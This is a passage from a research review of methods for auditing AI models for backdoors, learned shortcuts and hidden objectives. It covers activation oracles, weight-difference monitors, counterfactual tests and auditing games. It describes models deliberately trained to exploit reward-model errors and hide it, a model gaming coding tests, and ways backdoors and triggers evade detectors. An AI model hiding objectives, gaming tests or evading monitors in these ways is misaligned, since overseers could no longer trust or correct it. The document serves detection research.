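Steering could still be useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on prompts containing known triggers. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. Strengthening one feature produced the planted behaviour on 89% of ordinary prompts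 for a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, and on 78% for one that made it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country.

In principle, an auditor could train backdoors into their own models, find such features there, and strengthen those features in a suspect model. The results were uneven, however. Strengthening the same feature produced refusals on only 1% of prompts in a model with a backdoor that made it refuse harmless requests. The auditor would also need to steer a clean model in the same way to check whether steering alone produces the behaviour.

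Mahmoud and colleagues also used a probe like Anthropic's as a steering direction. Adding it often produced the planted behaviour, but subtracting it reduced the backdoor's success by 4% or less in three of six cases.

### Asking a model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after an activation. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

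The auditor writes a question that contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation $v$ from the suspect to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same size:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

An oracle trained on a base model's activations can also interpret fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. These tests favoured the oracle because the researchers knew what kind of secret to ask about, and the models were using the secret in the conversations they examined. Even so, a black-box method beat the oracle in one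 of the three sets of secret-keeping tests.

Oracles often answer confidently when they are wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by drawing ten answers for each item and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. On one version of the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer.

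Agreement doesn't help if an oracle is consistently wrong. Oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the truth. On a test for flattery, one was right only half the time, although comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor who asked whether a model was hiding something could easily be misled by a "No".

An oracle can also answer correctly without finding anything hidden. Bauer and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the conversation could. To show that the oracle has found something hidden, an auditor needs to ask questions that the visible text does not answer.

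### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

An auditor who has a reference model can subtract its activations from the suspect model's on the same prompt, which leaves only the effect of fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle these differences, taken on harmless prompts, for six models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. On average, the oracle gave an investigator agent enough information to identify the subject of the training, but generally not enough to tell that the advice was bad.

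Haselhorst and colleagues also tested activation matching, described earlier, on a backdoor triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method picked out a group of prompts about role-playing an archaic character, but none of them activated the backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* uses the weight difference to decide which activations to monitor. For two matrices in each layer, the auditor subtracts the base model's weights and computes the singular value decomposition

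$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Fine-tuning most changed what the matrix adds to the residual stream along the directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$. The monitor keeps the top 20 directions for each matrix. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor flags any conversation that produces a similarity outside the recorded range for a direction, then widens the range to include it.

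False alarms become rarer as the monitor gathers data. If conversations are drawn from the same source, the $n$-th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can reach 1% sooner, because one unusual conversation often sets new extremes in several directions at once.

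| Backdoored models | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tunes, five types of trigger | 100% for four, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tunes, three types of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Models poisoned through training on human feedback | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% for one model. They think detection was weak there because two of the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration data, the conversations used to set the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. A monitor can therefore treat a trigger as normal if it appears in the calibration data.

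The false-alarm rates are low for a test, but on a busy service a rate of 0.5% would still produce 5,000 alarms per million normal conversations. A black-box detector did far worse, catching between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate on the models poisoned through human feedback.

The monitor can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. This helps a company running the model, which could block an attack as it happens, but not an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

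Ordinary conversations can still reveal broader effects of fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million of them through three public models and had another model summarise those with the most extreme scores. The summaries suggested that one model, Qwen, had learned to use emoji, and in a follow-up test it used them in half of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. OLMo's developers had published its training data, so the researchers could check that model's results, and they found the prompts for an image generator that the method had pointed to. But the method can miss subjects that are in the training data, since none of the summaries mentioned politics, which made up about 2% to 4% of it.

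### Translating the difference into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the directions from *Watch the Weights* into words, so the auditor doesn't need any conversations. A direction in the middle of the network has no obvious meaning as a word because later layers will transform it. The researchers therefore used a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. The score of every token for direction $u_i$ is

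$$s = W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell u_i),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final activations into token scores. Computing $J_\ell$ requires running the base model on ordinary text, but only once for each base model. The suspect doesn't have to run at all.

The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model mention whales when the trigger appeared. The best version of the method ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 tokens, followed by "the" and "for". That version put a word associated with the planted behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Six of the 12 were variants built to evade some methods.

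Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked about as well on some of the unmodified backdoors. But attackers can hide a backdoor from comparisons of weights, or from comparisons of activations and outputs, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion. An auditor with a reference model should therefore use both kinds of comparison.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, the method ranked words about refusal just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. A separate search for the trigger ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, but it also ranked the trigger high in those models' controls.

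The 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate, because the researchers scored the lists by looking for words they had chosen in advance. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious, and a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce a similar list. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted with a much smaller share might not stand out from the effects of legitimate training.

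### A second persona that reviews the first

Another approach is to fine-tune the audited model to report on itself. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't change the behaviour under review. The auditor then switches the adapter on and asks the model to review its answer and end with a pass or a fail.

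To create the training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task with neutral instructions and with instructions that encouraged a fault, such as flattery. A stronger model wrote the reviews using both versions. The reviews could therefore contain information that a reader of one answer would not have, which should make the adapter less likely to merely imitate an outside reviewer.

The main test used the replicated model, described earlier, that exploits quirks in its scoring software and had been trained not to admit it.

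| Reviewer | Faulty answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The test model itself | 0% | 100% |
| An untouched Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The test model with its second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The written reviews sometimes named the quirk behind an answer, such as a preference for giving countries' populations in brackets. The quirks were fictional, so an outside model would have had no information about them. These reviews are therefore good evidence that the persona drew on information in the suspect's weights. The scores alone are weaker evidence, because some of the gap may come from the untouched Llama's lack of training as a reviewer. Each version of the adapter was also trained only once, and the figures are for the best of several review instructions.

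Half of the answers in the test were faulty. If only one in a hundred were, about 17% of the persona's alarms would be correct. The persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them, so an auditor still has to anticipate some kinds of fault. On other topics missing from its training, it was more accurate than a probe (90.6% against 81.0% on a model with 14 billion weights).

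A user can also manipulate the persona through the conversation it reviews. Dietz and colleagues used Petri to try to obtain a harmful answer that the persona would approve. With a general review instruction, Petri succeeded after about four attempts on average. A more specific instruction stopped 50 further attempts on one model but made no difference on another.

The researchers also switched the persona on in an empty conversation, with no faulty answer to review, and asked it about itself. In many cases it admitted to exploiting the scoring software and listed some of the quirks. The researchers did not measure how often these lists were right. An auditor could use these answers as leads, then test whether the model behaves as described.

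## Finding learned shortcuts that nobody planted

The cue behind a learned shortcut, unlike a backdoor's trigger, is usually common in ordinary inputs, because otherwise the model would have had little chance to learn it. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. But using the cue raises the model's score on a test set from the same source as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will work elsewhere, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out.

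In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, then trained classifiers on these photographs. They trained other classifiers on photographs where the watermark appeared equally often on both animals or not at all. The table shows the AUROC of each group of classifiers at telling dogs from cats.

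| Watermark in the training images | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifiers that learned the shortcut have the highest score in the table, so someone who chose a model by its score on data from the same source would have chosen one of them.

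### The chest X-ray case

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to diagnose the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learned. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

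The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. Networks trained on the Spanish images had the same problem in reverse, even though their positive and negative examples came from one region.

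To find out what the networks were relying on, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image corners, arrows, and the markers that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers then trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

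The most convincing evidence came from swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these changed the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four did so for the negative image.

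The Spanish test also missed some shortcuts, because some cues carry over between hospitals. The networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between sick and healthy patients in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

An auditor without the training data could have run the Spanish test and swapped the markers, but would first have had to think of testing the markers. The generative network was a source of such ideas, but it needed both halves of the training data. An auditor with the data can also check it directly for cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each recognise one image property, such as sharpness. If one of these classifiers can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones,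 a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

### How much the auditor must already suspect

| Method | What the auditor must suspect | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on independently collected data | Nothing specific, but the cue must be absent or paired differently in the new data | Correct labels for the new data |
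| Editing one feature at a time | The cue itself | A way to change the cue and nothing else |
| Generating counterfactual images | Nothing specific, but someone must recognise what changed | A generator that can depict the cue |
| Synthesising inputs for a unit or class | Which unit or class to examine | White-box access, in most versions |
| Paired prompts for language models | The cue, unless software proposes it | Realistic inputs for the task |

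Editing gives the clearest answer when the edit changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve in medical images. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. The researchers suspected that diagnostic models use one disease as a cue for others, since very ill patients often have several. They added six conditions, one at a time, to normal X-rays and ran the results through four existing models. All four raised their estimates for diseases that the researchers had not asked the tool to add. Even in Ark+, the model that relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised these estimates by 20 to 58 percentiles.

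Some of those increases may have been correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images found that the tool had also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of cases for most conditions, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those cases was right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see.

A counterfactual image is a photograph that a generator has altered until the classifier gives a different answer. The auditor compares it with the original to see what changed the answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a classifier of hair colour whose training data contained few blond men. When the generator altered images of blond women to make the classifier label them non-blond, it sometimes turned them into blond men. The auditor didn't have to suspect beforehand that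 sex was the cue, but still had to notice the change.

In synthesis, the auditor starts without a photograph and adjusts an artificial image until the model responds strongly to it. DeepInspect does the same, but here the target can be a single unit as well as a class, and a penalty discourages images that look unnatural. If an image built for one class is full of something unrelated to it, that thing may be a shortcut. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) narrows the search to images that the model confidently assigns to a class although their internal representation resembles no known class. The method is designed to detect sabotage in which an attacker mislabels a whole category of images. It needs no training data and produces a picture of the mislabelled category, but an accidental cue may be much fainter. A synthesised image also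 shows only what the model would respond to, which may differ from what it relies on in real photographs.

Another approach compares how strongly a model relies on an internal feature to recognize a class with how often the feature and the class occur together. A feature that matters a lot to the model but rarely accompanies the object in more representative images is probably a shortcut. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applied this method to a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had found the same two shortcuts, which is good support for the method, though two classes are a small sample.

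### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

Heat maps seem to let an auditor find a shortcut without already suspecting it, since the auditor can look at what they highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models in which they had planted shortcuts. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In each task they tied one class to a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the tied class, and as sound if none of the cues moved more than 10%.

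They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, a concept method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and a ranking of training examples by their influence on a prediction. An auditor without the training data can't use the third.

On X-rays with the tag, the heat maps of faulty bone-age models marked it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the heat maps of sound models, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The concept method detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user tested for those concepts.

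Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew which kinds of cue might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
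|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores made uninformed participants more hesitant about the faulty model, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. Only people who had concept scores and knew about the possible cues rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanation methods and argued that some of them may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

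The 2026 watermark experiment is further evidence against heat maps. Clark and colleagues applied five popular heat-map methods to their cat and dog classifiers. Researchers had used one of these methods, with the same settings, in a well-known 2019 demonstration that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. All five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the classifier had learned to use it, even when the training images had no watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its usefulness as a cue in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all.

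A highlighted object is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut if it has sharp edges or otherwise stands out. This includes the side markers in the chest X-rays, which a heat map might have highlighted anyway. The swap experiment doesn't have this weakness because it measured the network's output. Heat maps can still suggest what to edit if the cue is visible, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can also use traces in medical images that people don't readily see.

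### Letting software propose the cue

If every reliable test has to start from a suspicion, one solution is to generate many suspicions and test them all. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that does this by generating images, editing them and checking the scores that a vision model gives them. The agent might guess that a model relies on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. It then generates images of teddy bears inside and outside such settings and compares the scores. If the scores don't differ as predicted, it looks for what the high-scoring images have in common and revises its guess, perhaps to the model relying on a child playing with the bear. The agent usually stopped after two to four rounds of testing.

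The researchers tested the agent on 130 artificial models with known dependencies. Each combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the detector's score if a certain attribute was missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of simpler methods. Ten other models each depended on two attributes. When a model needed both attributes, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An auditor who finds one shortcut should therefore keep looking for others.

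The agent found that two released models relied on background cues. CLIP, which matches images to text, used classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, used crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which would be dangerous in a car. There is no known right answer to check these findings against, though the models' scores changed as predicted on newly generated images. The agent did worse on dependencies that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that prefers men. Every test model had a dependency, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model without any.

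For language models, the equivalent of an edited image is a pair of prompts that differ in one detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and, without seeing the audited model's answers, proposes features that might sway a decision. For each feature, software writes two versions of every application, with and without the feature, and submits both to the audited model.

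Only the pairs with different decisions carry information. Let $b$ be the number of applicants approved only with the feature and $c$ the number approved only without it. If the feature made no difference, each such pair would be like a coin toss, so

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would rarely be far from zero. Suppose that among 2,500 applicants $b$ is 220 and $c$ is 130. The feature raises the approval rate by 3.6 percentage points, and $z$ is 4.8, far too large for chance. Testing many features makes a lucky result more likely, so the threshold becomes stricter with each feature added. The software also drops any feature that the model openly cites in its reasoning in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because the aim is to find influences the model doesn't mention.

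Across seven models, Arcuschin and colleagues found influences of 1.5 to 6 percentage points that the models did not mention. Some involved sex and ethnicity, which earlier researchers had tested by hand. Others were new, such as a formal tone in loan applications, which raised Gemma 3 27B's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points. The procedure also caught 34 of 40 secret biases that the researchers had written into a model's instructions as a check.

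The method can test only features that a model proposes. The rewriting is also imperfect, and an automatic check discarded 42% of the proposed features because the two versions differed in other ways. A positive result shows that a feature affects decisions, but not whether that influence is unjustified or came from a coincidence in the training data.

### Natural trojans in TrojAI

Some shortcuts work so reliably that a backdoor scanner flags them. *EX-RAY* (2021), which introduced the filter for similar classes described earlier, reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones and caused many false alarms.

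The programme's evaluators later counted the clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the teams misjudged. Reese and colleagues report that these made up 4% to 14% of clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds and 3% or less in the other three, including the second. These shares are much lower than 40% partly because a model can have a natural backdoor without misleading most of the best detectors, some of which may have learned to filter such cases out.

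The misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model robust. In one round, a single dataset out of 11 accounted for half of the 36 misjudged models. But many models with the same settings were not misjudged, and the evaluators did not establish that the misjudged ones contained shortcuts.

The evaluators then looked for natural triggers directly, in models that classify traffic signs. For each model they optimised a small patch, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, to make the model misread signs of one class. This is essentially trigger inversion. In backdoored models the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger's effect. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model misread signs as the class the attacker had chosen. After the evaluators removed patches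 that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. The remaining patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural trojans did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) concluded that natural backdoors are widespread and as dangerous as planted ones, which is more worrying than TrojAI's result. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because TrojAI's evaluators tried only patches that resembled their own triggers, on models that had defences against altered inputs.

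The evaluators also developed a score for shortcuts in satellite images. Suppose a model has learned to associate sports fields with schools. An army could then build a football pitch on a base to make the model mistake it for a school. The score compares the model's error rate on images of one class with and without some attribute. If the model gets $m$ of $n$ images wrong with the attribute and $m'$ of $n'$ wrong without it, then

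$$S = \frac{m/n - m'/n'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. The difference may also come from something correlated with the time of day, such as the part of the world in the picture. The auditor needs labelled images and a list of attributes to test, but not the training data.

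The evaluators proposed checking whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but left this for later work. It is therefore still a hypothesis that shortcuts explain the false alarms for TrojAI's models in general.

### When an accident looks like an attack

*EX-RAY* argues that the distinction matters because nobody should blame developers for unavoidable similarities between classes, and because users can often keep a model with these similarities if they take precautions. But a fault's effects matter more than its origin when someone is deciding whether to use a model. The football pitch would hide the base whether the model had learned the association by accident or someone had planted it. An auditor doesn't need to know where a trigger came from to measure how often it works and judge how easily someone could produce it.

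Whether a shortcut was planted or learned by accident matters more for deciding what to investigate next. Sabotage is a reason to doubt everything else from the same supplier, and the attacker may have planted other triggers that the scan missed. If the model learned the shortcut by accident, the next place to look is other models trained on similar data, whoever made them.

An auditor who has only the weights can look for indirect evidence of whether a trigger was planted. A trigger that resembles the target class, or that also works on unrelated models for the same task, is more likely to be accidental. But an attacker could choose a natural-looking trigger to make it seem accidental, so the auditor should report what the trigger does and leave intent open. If the supplier still has the training data, searching it for the cue may settle the question. Many copies of the same odd pattern,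 all with wrong labels, would suggest poisoning, whereas a shortcut usually comes from correctly labelled examples in which the cue happens to be common.

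## Experiments that compare levels of access

The tests described so far used different models and different faults, so their success rates can't show how much an auditor would gain from more access. To measure that, researchers have to keep the fault the same and vary what the auditors may use. Anthropic did this in an auditing game where some of its researchers planted a fault in a model and four teams who knew nothing about the fault tried to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

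### One hidden objective, four teams

The planted objective was to please the reward model. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use it to score a chatbot's answers during training. If it makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They generated articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented the errors as the findings of an Oxford study, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to keep its reasons secret.

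The researchers held back the other five errors to check whether the model had learned a general objective or just 47 habits. The model began to exploit those five too. It also sometimes exploited a new error after reading about it in a news article in its prompt.

Three teams received the weights and a large sample of the training data, much as a developer's own auditors would. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

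| Team | Access | Found the objective | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, so this result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears. Team 3 queried the model and searched the data, so its main advantage over Team 4 was access to the data. All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample. They could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or asking the model.

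Team 3 wrote the start of a private planning note for the model, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it hundreds of times. The continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which the team took as search terms. The team had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name, which worked because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Marks and colleagues are confident that searching for the terms from the continuations would have worked immediately afterwards.

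Team 1 was a single researcher with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. The training texts that activated one of these features most strongly included the invented documents, which is how the researcher found them. Team 2 took longer to reach a similar feature. It first catalogued the model's odd habits and found planning notes that someone had accidentally left in 44 of about 70,000 training conversations. It then found the feature by giving the model a list of the habits.

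After the game, Marks and colleagues entered Team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit, so the fastest success in the game didn't depend on the weights either. The autoencoder still had an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, while the autoencoder's features about reward models still activated.

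### What the model revealed without the data

Team 4 never identified the cause and found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, such as when it asked the model to rate its own tendency to please people and the average answer was 8.5 out of 10. But the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model separately. The other teams could see that the training conversations didn't demonstrate all of the habits.

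Queries could still reveal the answer. In later tests with Team 3's planning note, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16% described specific habits the model had learned. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the model's texts revealed something about the errors. When asked about the Oxford study by name, the model would describe it and list all 52 errors. So Team 4 failed because it didn't know what to ask, and it might have succeeded with more time or luck.

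Those rates probably overstate what queries would reveal about a real hidden objective. The model had been trained on thousands of words stating its objective, and Marks and colleagues point out that an objective that arose by accident might never be stated in the training data. For technical reasons, the team also trained the model not to confess for only a short time.

In the open replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 on the same invented documents and then trained it not to confess. An automated interrogator often succeeded before the training against confessions, but it got almost no confessions from the finished model, even when the researchers told it the secret or let it prefill answers.

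The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder made for ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model put countries' populations in brackets, recommended films or urged people to vote. An auditor who noticed this could infer that these unrelated habits had a common cause. But in ordinary Llama, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes to text about AI. The researchers could connect the feature to reward models because they had the invented documents and saw that it responded to those too. They did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether a team with only the weights would have noticed the feature or understood it.

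### Thirteen sets of tools

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with 14 planted behaviours, uses an investigator agent instead. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and set its standing instructions. Twelve of the sets added one more tool.

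| Extra tool | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn or raw text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with another model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
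| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools gave the agent no more access than the tools in the second row. They differed by having a second model write a varied set of prompts, run them all and give the agent the results.

The 58.0% is an average over models that differed greatly in how easy they were to audit. Half had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. In a separate account, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training in secrecy, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger of two forms of secrecy training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, but the document-trained models were still much easier to audit. With the best tool, the agent identified their behaviour in more than 80% of audits. This makes sense, because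 raw text completion tends to make a model write documents, and these models had learned from documents about themselves.

On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, the average over all tool sets was only 22.2%. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of test model is closer to a real model with a hidden objective. If the real model's objective arose without anyone describing it, the kind that is harder to audit seems closer.

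The five tools that use activations helped mainly on the easiest models. These tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points with the stronger secrecy training.

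Activation tools could make a large difference in single cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No activation tool helped the agent find this, perhaps because most of these tools examined the model on 50 general prompts, which may not have mentioned Anthropic. When the model generated the user's turn, it produced messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

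### Why good tools didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool on its own, without the agent. Some tools that revealed useful evidence in those tests didn't raise the agent's success rate. One reason is that the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

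Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Petri helped with a model that gave in to users who were wrong, but it made the agent miss other behaviours that it would normally have found. Steering towards honesty was worse because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

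The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features about programming competitions, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent decided that the model was flattering the user.

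These failures reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. A stronger agent might change the ranking of the tools, particularly those whose output is hard to interpret.

### The sandbagging game

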